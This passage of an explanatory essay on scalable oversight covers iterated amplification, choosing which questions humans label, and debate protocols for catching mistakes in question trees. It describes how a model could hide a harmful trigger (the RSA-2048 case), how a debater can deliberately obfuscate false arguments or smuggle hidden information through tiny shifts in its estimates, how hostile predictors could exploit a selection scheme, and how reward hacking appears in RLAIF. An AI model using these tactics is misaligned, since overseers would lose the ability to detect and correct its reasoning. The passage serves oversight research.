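| Union find | What label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point closer to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
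| Shortest path | How far is it from *x* to *y*? | Find the first step on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries matching this pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

The program was called relatively few times because a second model learned to imitate it and generated the training answers. A model that learned directly from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved the tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, though it used about twice as much computation per question because it had to produce its own training answers.

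Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more calls to H, because people, unlike a program, don't always split the same kind of question in the same way. The developers also had to keep collecting H's decisions to train the imitator, because the subanswers H received changed as the model improved.

These experiments involved no choice of which subquestions to expand, because the model answered every subquestion directly. The method still succeeded on every task, partly because the designers had chosen the training questions carefully.

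### A distribution that covers every subquestion

In the permutation powering task, for example, σ is a shuffle of 64 items and σ^*k*(*x*) is the place where item *x* ends up after the shuffle is applied *k* times. To find σ^45(*x*), H asks for σ^22(*x*), asks where another 22 shuffles would take the result, and looks up one more shuffle. Questions about 22 shuffles lead to questions about 11, then 5, then 2, which H can answer by looking up single shuffles.

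The model therefore needs practice on 22, 11, 5 and 2 as well as on 45. The designers divided the powers into five ranges, picked a range at random, and then picked a power at random within it:

| Range of *k* | Chance of each power | Power in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 10% | 2 |
| 4–7 | 5% | 5 |
| 8–15 | 2.5% | 11 |
| 16–31 | 1.25% | 22 |
| 32–63 | 0.625% | 45 |

Halving a power moves it down one range, so every subquestion is twice as likely to come up in training as the question it came from. If the designers had drawn *k* evenly from 2 to 63, more than half of the training questions would have been in the top range and only 3% in the bottom one.

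The bottom range needs more than 3% because every other range depends on it, while practice on 45 shuffles helps only the top range. The amplified answer for 45 shuffles is right only if the model gets two questions about 22 shuffles right. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time on powers 2 and 3, errors are independent, and training copies the amplified answers perfectly. Accuracy then falls to 98% in the next range, followed by 96%, 92% and 85%. Raising accuracy in the bottom range to 99.9% would raise it to 98.4% in the top one. The experiment showed smaller losses in the same direction.

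Someone training a model on transit questions would have no such neat set of ranges. Christiano and colleagues warn that a realistic project might start with the questions people care about, and its designer would then have to build a distribution that also covers their subquestions. A model trained only on which of two designs is better gets no practice at estimating how often trains will be out of service, so it will give H poor answers to that subquestion. The distribution also determines how much of the model's limited capacity goes to each kind of question.

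One remedy is to add every subquestion H asks to the training set. But sampling evenly from the 121-question tree will mostly train the model on small factual questions, because 81 of the questions are at the bottom and only one is at the top. Giving each level an equal share of the training samples, as in permutation powering, makes the top question as common as all 81 bottom questions together.

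### Summarising books from the bottom up

OpenAI faced this choice when it trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. The resulting tree typically had about 200 passages at the bottom, 20 summaries one level up, and a few more above them.

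Since the program did all the splitting, the main choice left was where in the tree to collect human labels. Labellers either wrote a summary or picked the better of two model-written ones. Reading a whole book took them over 12 hours, more than 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

Wu and colleagues began with only the opening passages of each book, the 10 to 13 that feed into the first higher-level summary. The model's summaries were poor at first, and asking people to combine them would have wasted their time. Once the passage summaries looked reasonable, the labellers also worked on that first higher-level summary. In the last phase, Wu and colleagues used the whole tree, choosing a level at random and then a task within that level. They had no formal rule for moving to the next phase and did so when they thought the model was "good enough".

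Most of the benefit came from the early phases of training. More training on passages generally improved the ratings of summaries one level up. Models trained only on the opening part of the tree did about as well on entire books as models trained on all of it. On BookSum, a public test of book summaries, the largest model scored 43.2 on one measure of word overlap after training on the opening part and 41.5 after training on the full tree. On average, the best models still wrote much worse summaries than people did, although OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) reports that 5% of the models' summaries were rated 6 out of 7, similar to the average human-written summary.

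Training on the full tree was disappointing, and the final version of the largest model was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Labellers agreed less when the summaries they had to combine were incoherent, so labels from higher levels were less reliable. The mix of tasks may also have been wrong, since only about a third of the tasks in reinforcement learning involved summarising passages, though these make up about 200 of the roughly 220 tasks in a book.

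The evidence on sampling is mixed. The best full-tree model was worse on passages and better at higher levels than the model trained on the opening part, as we'd expect if it had trained on too few passages. But the final model was worse at every level, and Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck.

Another reason to put labels at the bottom is that some mistakes are visible only to someone who reads the original passage. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which above the bottom level consists of other summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller one level up would see only the marriage proposal and would mark a summary that repeated it as accurate.

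How tasks are grouped can matter as much as where they are. A labeller took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 to compare two. Doing three comparisons on the same passage cut the reading time to about 0.8 minutes per comparison. Including reading time, a comparison then took 2.3 minutes, while a written summary took 6.5. The model in the 2018 experiments similarly processed each set of facts once and answered many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. On the transit question, a person who has just read the construction budget should probably answer several questions about it.

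### Rare errors and random questions

Both projects randomly sampled the questions they put to H or to labellers from the chosen distribution. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano recommended active learning instead, so that people spend their time on the cases most likely to be informative. He was mainly concerned with systems that learn from ratings of their own answers. A developer can't reuse these ratings for a new system that gives different answers, and even the same system needs new ones as it changes.

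Christiano's *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control* works out how badly choosing questions at random could do. Suppose a system predicts a human's answers to 100,000 questions a day, and the human has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if even one prediction is unacceptable. Christiano assumes that some predictor is good enough, and that the system's total loss on the questions put to the human can never exceed that predictor's by more than 10 bits. One bit is the extra loss from giving the right answer half as much probability.

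On a bad day, the system's expected loss over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit more than the good predictor's. A randomly chosen question accounts, on average, for only a hundred-thousandth of that excess, so using up the 10 bits could take 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years.

Choosing the question well reduces this to about 1,000 days. Suppose there are 1,000 equally plausible hypotheses about how the human answers questions, and only one is right. Each makes one unusual prediction that contradicts the other 999. Every day, the system gets one question wrong because the other hypotheses outweigh the right one. If the system always asks the human about a question on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, each answer eliminates at least one of them. Christiano didn't think any strategy could guarantee fewer than 1,000 days with errors here, but he would have been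 very happy with a limit on those days that didn't depend on the number of questions per day.

This method needs an explicit list of hypotheses, which a neural network doesn't provide. The useful questions are those that a good-enough predictor would answer much better than the network, but nobody has that predictor to compare with. Asking the network to find questions it will answer badly is not enough, because some of those are unpredictable, like the colour of the stations, and the human's answers to them teach the system little.

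A question tree makes the problem harder because an error can spoil the top answer even if nobody expands the branch it comes from. In Christiano's example, H estimates the number of 100-bit primes by asking how many begin with each possible string of bits. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ such questions. Suppose the model would give an absurdly high count for primes beginning with 100100. Even if nobody ever asks that question, the model may predict this mistake when it answers the top question in a single call, and include it in the total.

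### Searching the tree for a disagreement

Jessica Taylor took up a simplified version of Christiano's problem in *a scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. There are several predictors, of which one is good, but nobody knows which. The others may be hostile. If the system went looking for the most contentious question, a hostile predictor could deliberately disagree about a strange question that is bad for a human to see. Taylor's scheme therefore uses only the questions that come up anyway:

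1. When a question arrives, the system compares the answers of the predictors that have scored well so far.
2. If they agree, it gives their shared answer without calling the human.
3. If they disagree significantly, the human answers, the system uses that answer, and every predictor receives a score for its prediction.

A hostile predictor can still wait and disagree at a moment when the system can't wait for a human. Taylor's partial solution was to predict which questions will come up and settle disagreements about them in advance. The search for these questions should be weak, so that hostile predictors have little control over what it finds. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of calls to the human would grow roughly in proportion to the number of predictors.

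Christiano objected that an amplified system's answers depend on a huge tree of questions, some of which might be unsafe to show to a real person. Taylor replied that a question unsafe for a person would probably be unsafe inside the tree too, and that if all the questions are safe, a simple search can find the disagreement. Christiano agreed and withdrew the objection.

In Taylor's search, H either answers question *X* or writes two questions, *Y* and *Z*. One copy of the system answers *Y*. Another gets *Z* together with the answer to *Y*, and its answer becomes the answer to *X*.

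Suppose two predictors disagree about which transit design is better. Both predict that H will ask which design costs less (*Y*) and then which is better given that answer (*Z*). The search moves to *Y* if they disagree about cost, and otherwise to *Z*, where the disagreement must be. It continues until it reaches a question on which they predict different actions by H, such as different estimates for a tunnel, and that question goes to the human.

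At each level, the search compares the predictors on H's next action and on *Y*. A tree with ten levels below the top question contains 2,047 questions, but searching it takes about 20 comparisons and one call to H.

The search assumes that each predictor's answer to a question follows from its predictions about the subquestions, but a distilled model won't always be consistent in this way. The predictors might disagree about *X* while agreeing about every subquestion below it. H isn't needed in that case, because the answers they agree on determine the answer to *X* and show which predictor gave a different one.

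Mistakes that all the predictors share are a more serious gap, because they cause no disagreement for the search to find. The search also misses any disagreement that doesn't affect the top-level answer, which is harmless for the present question but may matter for the next one.

### Choosing what to label for language models

Experiments from 2026 test related ideas on language models. Most concern preference training, in which a labeller picks the better of two responses to a prompt and the model learns to write responses like the preferred one. A reward model, trained on these choices, predicts which response the labeller would prefer.

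*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) comes closest to Taylor's rule. It trains an ensemble of reward models that start out different. For each prompt, every member votes for the best of 20 responses. The system measures disagreement by the entropy of the votes, which is 0 if all members choose the same response and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. Prompts with high disagreement go to the costly labeller, and the ensemble labels the rest.

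AERO also avoids questions like the colour of the stations. If every ensemble member gives two responses roughly even odds, the members' predictions agree, and a label would add little information. AERO therefore drops a pair when the members' average uncertainty is too high. For a single member, that means a probability between 29% and 71%. The system keeps a pair when half the members give one response a high probability and the other half give it a low one. The ensemble never trains on its own labels, because that would reinforce its mistakes.

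With the same number of costly labels, AERO produced better models than three other methods, though its lead over the strongest was small. Its threshold splits each batch of prompts into a high and a low group, so it can adapt to the batch without tuning. Because the threshold is relative, some prompts will normally go to the labeller even when the ensemble is reliable on all of them, whereas Hubinger's fixed threshold would let calls to H fall towards zero.

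Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied mathematics and logic problems, where the label is the correct answer. When a model trained on the majority vote among its own answers, it improved at first and then collapsed, because each wrong majority made the same mistake more likely. Leaving out the questions with wrong majorities prevented the collapse. Iterated amplification also trains a model on answers it helped to produce, so it could fail in the same way, although amplified answers should be better than a simple vote.

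They measure a question's value by how much the correct answer would change the training update. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and six agree on a wrong answer. If three of the others are right, the measure is 6.0. If none is right, it is 3.2, because the correct answer stops the model from learning the mistake but there is no successful attempt to learn from. A human answer is therefore worth more here when the model sometimes gets the question right.

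Computing this measure requires the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to estimate it. The system keeps the model's own answer where it seems reliable, requests the correct answer where the estimated value is highest, and drops the remaining questions from training. With correct answers for 20% of the questions, this method consistently outperformed training on majority answers alone and came much closer to the results of training with all the correct answers. Designers of amplification could also drop a question from training when its answer is doubtful and H has no time to check it.

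Other groups choose which two responses to compare. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble with 100 members and labelled the pair on which the members disagreed most. On a question about the sentiment of a comment, the method would compare "positive" with "neutral" rather than with "positive sentiment". It needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard method with 200,000. Some of this gain came from updating the model continuously instead of once at the end.

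Uncertainty did much worse in Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They compared several ways of choosing pairs and measured the improvement in a fine-tuned language model and in a reward model:

| Pair chosen | Gain for language model | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
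| Large possible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |

For the language model, choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing at random. For the reward model it worked slightly better, but the difference is within the noise. Pairs with a large gap in quality worked best for both, and training on them could match or beat earlier methods with a sixth of the labels. Melikidze and colleagues think a model learns more clearly from a good response paired with a bad one than from two responses of similar quality. The best question therefore depends on which model will learn from the answer. In amplification, the model, the imitator of H and the adversary might each need different questions.

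*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and active selection made each round of training take about 20 times as long. It did help one small model that sometimes lost much of its general ability during training. That model's average score on standard tests hardly changed with active selection, but fell by about 10 points with random selection, with large differences between runs.

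Differences in how the methods measure uncertainty may explain part of the conflict between these results. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, which picks prompts where a single model's responses are hard to predict. A prompt can score highly on this measure just because it has many good answers. Ensemble disagreement is meant to separate a lack of knowledge from this kind of variety, and both Singhal and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues got good results with it. But Melikidze and colleagues also used an ensemble to find their most uncertain pairs, and for the language model those pairs were worse than random ones.

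Unlike amplification, all five experiments used a model or an answer key in place of the human labeller. Each prompt was also separate, so a bad label on one couldn't spoil the answer to a question above it. Preference experiments also score a model by its average performance, which a few rare failures barely change. In Christiano's problem, a single failure in 100,000 questions is enough to make a day bad. Choosing questions at random can give good average performance and still take centuries to find the rare errors.

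### Correcting for an uneven sample

Choosing which questions to send to H distorts the measured error rate, just as choosing what to expand does. Suppose legal questions make up 10% of all questions but 50% of those sent to H, because the model is bad at them. If the model gets 50% of legal questions and 10% of the others wrong, its error rate is 30% on the questions sent to H, but 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14% on all questions.

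The importance weight of each example is its class's share of all questions divided by its share of the sample:

- legal questions: 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2
- all other questions: 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8

The weighted error rate is 0.5 × 0.2 × 50% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 10% = 14%, as it should be.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. Because the 50 legal questions get so little weight, the 100 examples estimate the overall error rate about as precisely as 61 random ones would. The sample still gives a much better estimate of the error rate on legal questions, because a random sample of 100 would contain only about 10 of them.

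Weights can't correct for questions that never reach H. AERO never sends the labeller prompts below its disagreement threshold, so if the ensemble is confidently wrong about a whole class of them, no label will reveal it. A minimum chance of selection would help, as it would with Hubinger's adversary. If the minimum is 2%, each extra answer stands for 50 questions, so it gets a weight of 50, compared with 1 for a question that H always sees. This gives a rough estimate that covers all the questions, including the low-disagreement ones.

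Whether to use the weights in training is a separate decision. With full weights, legal questions again make up 10% of the training signal, which removes most of the reason for sampling more of them. Without weights, they make up 50% of the training signal, and the model may get worse at everything else. A compromise is to use the square roots of the weights, 0.45 and 1.34, which brings legal questions to 25%.

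In the book project, passage summaries made up about 91% of the tasks in a tree but a third of the tasks in reinforcement learning. Reweighting the training tasks to match the tree would give each passage summary a weight of about 2.7 and each higher-level task a weight of about 0.14. Those weights would be right if every task mattered equally, but people read the final summary. To set the shares properly, a designer would need to know how much a mistake at each level damages that summary, which Wu and colleagues didn't measure.

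## Checking one path instead of the whole tree

Sometimes the model has already given an answer, and a person has to decide whether to trust it. The model may have produced it in one call or built it from thousands of subanswers, too many for anyone to read. The person then needs a selection rule to pick which branch to inspect for a mistake, if there is one.

### How good the guide has to be

When an answer in a question tree is wrong, either H combined the subanswers badly or at least one subanswer was wrong. Someone who keeps moving from a wrong answer to a wrong subanswer will therefore reach the original mistake in no more steps than the tree has levels. With two subquestions per question and ten levels, that takes at most 10 steps, even though the tree has 1,024 questions at the bottom.

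A model trained by iterated amplification approximates its own question tree, so a person can "unfold" an answer by asking the model for the subquestions and subanswers behind it. Unfolding the whole tree takes work proportional to its size. In *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, Hubinger claims that if a perfect adversary chooses which branch to unfold, the work grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size. Doubling the tree then adds one step. At 15 minutes a question, ten steps take two and a half hours, while the 1,024 bottom questions alone would take 256 hours.

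An imperfect guide soon loses the trail, because one wrong turn is enough to miss the mistake. The table gives the chance of reaching a single wrong answer at the bottom of the tree:

| Guide is right at each step | 10 levels (1,024 bottom questions) | 20 levels (about a million) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 75% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 50% (guessing) | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

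A guide that picks the right branch 90% of the time could still be useful. If its errors were independent between runs, seven runs down the ten-level tree would find the mistake 95% of the time, in 70 steps. But a trained model will tend to make the same wrong turn on each run. Adding random noise to its scores varies the path but also causes more wrong turns.

A path with no mistake on it is also weak evidence that the answer is right. If the answer had a 50% chance of being wrong beforehand, checking one path with the 90% guide and finding no mistake lowers that chance only to 39%.

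Using Hubinger's adversary to inspect an answer has two further limits. It misses mistakes that amplification repeats, just as it does when choosing what to expand. Also, the unfolded tree shows the reasoning behind the answer only if training was perfect, since a real distilled model may have reached its answer some other way.

### Letting an opponent choose the path

In debate, a model that benefits from finding a mistake chooses which branch to follow. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents against each other in a zero-sum game. The agents take turns making short statements, and a human judges which agent gave the most true and useful information.

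In the recursive form of debate, one debater, Alice, answers the question and supports her answer with subanswers. Her opponent, Bob, disputes one of them. Alice supports that one with further subanswers, and they continue until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle. In the transit case, Alice might say that the first design is better and give subanswers on usefulness, cost and risks. Bob disputes the cost, then the construction part of it, then the length of a tunnel. The judge looks up that length and doesn't have to read the other subanswers.

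Bob selects which branch to expand, and he learns to choose the one that will win him the current debate. This gives him a reason to look for the specific mistake, whereas Hubinger's adversary learns from past losses which answers tend to be bad. An honest Alice has to be right about every subanswer, since Bob may pick any of them.

Amplification and debate use the same splits, but amplification needs all the subanswers to build an answer, whereas debate starts from a finished answer and needs only the branch in dispute. On AXRP, the alignment researcher Beth Barnes contrasted the two on the task of choosing a destination. Amplification would give each part of the task to a model, while in debate two models would each propose a destination and criticise the other's proposal.

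The judge has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits a judge must inspect. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its two inputs. If there are *s* steps, the judge needs log₂ *s* bits to identify the step and three more for its claimed result and two inputs, which comes to 23 bits for a million steps. The paper also proves that if the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must inspect at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. The proofs assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the bad step.

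Hubinger's 2020 post *Synthesizing amplification and debate* combines the two methods by rewarding the model both for winning debates and for matching the amplified answers. The reward for winning encourages the model to find weak branches, but on its own it would also encourage empty persuasion. The second reward counters this by moving the model towards what a person would conclude with its help. How well this works depends on the balance between the two rewards and on whether a debater can find the weak branch.

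### Mistakes that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that a debater often can't identify the flawed step in a wrong argument. They ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and improved the rules as problems came up. For example, when a debater kept steering the discussion back to the same question, they made each debater give up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. If neither was willing to, the debate ended. But they found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, where both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can say which step fails.

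They give a recipe for building one in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Alice then defends each claim in the same way, using a new statement each time.

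After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. Each claim, taken alone, is 99.9% likely to be true. Bob is certain that the argument fails, but he can only pick a claim at random, like the guide in the last row of the table, so the judge has to search the whole tree instead of following one path for ten steps. A judge who checks 50 claims finds the false one about 5% of the time.

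The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. Suppose Alice's 1,024 steps are all correct and necessary, and a dishonest Bob says that each has a small chance of being wrong. Every step the judge checks will be correct, but so would almost every step in a dishonest argument. If errors are independent, the judge needs 99.99% confidence in each step to be 90% confident in the conclusion. In two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the largest disagreement over any final step was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

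A commenter suggested that the honest debater could open a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may suspect obfuscation because they have solved many similar problems, and that this experience is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like that.

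A reply under their post describes the equivalent problem in amplification, where H splits a question into subquestions that include some the model can't answer. Without unpacking the whole tree, a person can't always tell a tree with such a split and a wrong answer from a good tree with a right one. This can happen even when H is honest, because H may not know which questions the model can't answer.

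### The RSA-2048 case

RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit product of two primes, chosen to be too hard to factor. A standard test can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. Barnes and Christiano imagine a dishonest debater who claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. Anyone who could reliably say which, each time the range of possible factors is split, could factor the number.

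The smaller of the two primes is below 2^1,024, so a perfect adversary that halved the range each time would find it in about 1,024 steps. The path is short, but choosing the correct half at each step is as hard as factoring. Hubinger's logarithm measures the number of steps and leaves out the computation needed to make these choices.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof of the test. They worried more about the physics arguments, which had no such feature for the honest debater to point out.

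Hubinger wrote that an "RSA-2048-style failure" could keep people from identifying harmful reasoning even if the model and the adversary aren't cooperating. For example, a model might behave well unless somebody shows it the factors of the number RSA-2048. Testers can't produce that input, and neither can an adversary with ordinary computing power. In a question tree, the harmful branch would exist, but no guide could work out which branch to open to find it.

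This matters for inspection during training. In one proposal from Hubinger's 2020 overview, a human uses the current model to help check for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever the target of training changes. Hubinger warned that even an overseer stronger than the model might not find what the model hides.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) develops one way to stop Alice from hiding a mistake. She writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find the mistake by going through the steps, so an honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. To claim that RSA-2048 has no factors by ruling out one range after another, Alice would have to write out a check of every candidate, which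 she couldn't finish.

Human judgments are often uncertain, and the protocol has a version for that case, which Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate:

1. At each step, Alice estimates the probability that the next result is "yes".
2. Copies of the two debaters supply random numbers, which together decide the result using Alice's estimate, so neither debater controls it.
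3. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks an estimate is wrong.
4. The judge then samples human judgments on that one step and compares their average with Alice's estimate.

The guarantee holds only if small errors have little effect on the final answer. A constant *K* limits how much the probability of a final "yes" can change when the probabilities of individual judgments change slightly. With *K* = 1, Alice loses if the judge finds her estimate off by at least 1/600, and measuring a difference that small takes tens of millions of samples. The theoretical achievement is that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but no team of people could supply that many samples.

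Holland and colleagues also show that even when the verdict is right, Alice can pass on information unrelated to the debate. She can shift many estimates, each by less than the judge will notice, and encode the information in the pattern of shifts. Even when each shift reveals very little, the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest having Bob look for small errors in the same direction across several rounds, which would limit this strategy but not eliminate it.

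The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is how much the debaters must write. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the judge may need only one query, but the debaters' work still grows with the whole tree. This hardly matters for the 121-question transit tree, since a model can easily write 121 answers, and a person can check one in 15 minutes instead of spending 30 hours on the whole tree. But a tree with 99 subquestions per question and four levels has about 96 million questions at the bottom, and each further level multiplies the work by 99.

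### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single path but no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits the question into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses the subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she has the direction right, she gets a reward that depends on the size of his error. Otherwise she gets no reward.

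Suppose an argument depends on ten subclaims all being true, but exactly one is false and nobody knows which. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob has a one in ten chance of picking the false one. If he instead estimates probabilities, he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still put the chance that all ten are true at zero. The subclaim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way one level down, he is off by at most 1 point. Alice therefore earns almost nothing, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

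A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a correct argument, so the protocol also needs stability. A split is ρ-stable if the combined answer has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subanswer has at most an ε chance. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, so small errors add up. In the transit example, where losses were assumed to add, the largest possible ρ is the sum of the weights, 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1, which makes the question very stable.

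The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so that catching Bob late outweighs anything Alice lost before. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates. The main theorem has two parts, where *d* is the number of levels:

- **An honest Alice can win.** If she can answer every subquestion correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
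- **A dishonest Alice can't gain much.** For any strategy she adopts, some Bob can hold her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly.

The second part doesn't depend on stability. If Alice has only a fragile argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, which makes the system less useful but doesn't reward a false answer. Many mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in the proof-checking language Lean and reserving their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

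Bob's work is "comparable" to Alice's only in a loose sense, because the bound on his computation includes the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 10.7 billion for ten. The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, not any particular one. According to the July 2026 revision, an earlier version of the theorem relied on a wrong definition of stability, which the revision's last three authors found and fixed.

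### The price of a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026 by the same three authors and Brown-Cohen, presents a protocol that covers the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice splits the question and answers every subquestion. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subquestion at random to pursue. The probability of picking each subquestion is calculated from how much the conclusion depends on its answer, so Bob doesn't need to know which answers are wrong.

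Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really do. The more support Alice claims, the more of her answers have to be false, and the easier it is to catch her:

| Papers Alice says support the claim | False answers, at least | Chance that a random pick finds one | Paths needed on average, over four levels |
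|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 6,250,000 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 227 |
| 90 | 41 | 46% | 23 |

The last column assumes that every split on the path has the same form. In the second row, a path takes 227 checks in a tree with 96 million bottom questions. The first row is close to an obfuscated argument, and the protocol deals with it by letting Bob object to a claim that rests on a single paper.

In general, if no split has a sensitivity above ρ, one run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. Li and colleagues prove that this is essentially the best possible. If every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that can learn about human judgment only by asking for judgments must ask for on the order of ρ^*d*. For an argument that needs all its steps, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and the method is no more efficient than searching the whole tree.

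This limit applies to the worst case, in which nothing about a wrong step reveals the error. A trained adversary could still do better on ordinary mistakes, which often follow patterns. But to protect against deliberately hidden mistakes, a designer has to choose splits that still lead to the right answer when a few subanswers are wrong. The sensitivity calculation also measures how much each subanswer matters, which Hubinger's scores did not.

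The new protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the 2025 protocol, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, which makes training harder.

Some of these problems may not need two debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single prover, and Li and colleagues describe one of its conditions as a special case of low sensitivity. However, the single-prover approach requires everyone to fix the full computation in advance, whereas debaters can choose how to split the problem as they go.

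### Tests with language models

Recent experiments support using debate to train models or advise judges, but they don't test whether debate finds hidden mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares debate training with training a single model on a judge's scores, using mathematics problems and a language model as judge. The single model's scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Debate training reduced this problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helped a weaker judge more than advice from one side did, provided that the judge was above a certain level of ability. The pairs that met this condition included Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge.

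Prover-estimator debate has done worse so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play both roles on questions about long passages. Larger language models stood in for the human judge. The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve, and the smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover barely changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

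Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from training. Their results don't establish this, because their experiments used small models, shallow trees and a noisy judge, all of which they list as limitations. They also trained the estimator on the judge's verdicts instead of the protocol's rewards. They do show that the theorem's assumptions are hard to meet, because a prover that can't write relevant subclaims can't offer a stable split.

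They didn't measure obfuscation. They propose to make the judge's verdicts reliable, train the estimator separately until its probabilities improve, and only then try deep trees with deliberately hidden flaws.

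## Testing whether a selection rule improves answers

Prover-estimator debate has a proof behind it but still did poorly when small models ran it. Most selection rules have no proof, so a designer has to test them. Making more calls often improves the answer regardless of which subquestions get them, so a selection rule is useful only if it improves the answer more than a simpler rule would with the same number of calls.

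### What to compare a rule with

Take the transit question with a budget of 7 calls, enough for one expansion, or 14 calls, enough for two. The chance of a right top answer under six rules is:

| Rule | 7 calls | 14 calls |
|---|---|---|
| No expansion | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Even split | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Random choice | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| Lowest confidence first | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| Largest gain first | 84.0% | 90.0% |
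| Perfect chooser | 94.7% | 97.6% |

The even split again gives every subquestion too few calls to expand it. Fixed depth is missing from the table because it takes 21 calls, and a fair test would give the other rules 21 calls too. With 14 calls, the confidence rule and the gain rule expand the same two subquestions, so a test at that budget alone couldn't distinguish them.

The perfect chooser is given which direct answers are wrong and expands the ones that matter most. The table assumes that expansion works as well on those as on average. A designer can simulate this chooser only on questions with known answers, but it shows how much a better rule could gain. With 7 calls, taking the largest gain first beats random choice by 2.5 points, and perfect choice beats random choice by 13.2, so the gain rule achieves about a fifth of the possible improvement.

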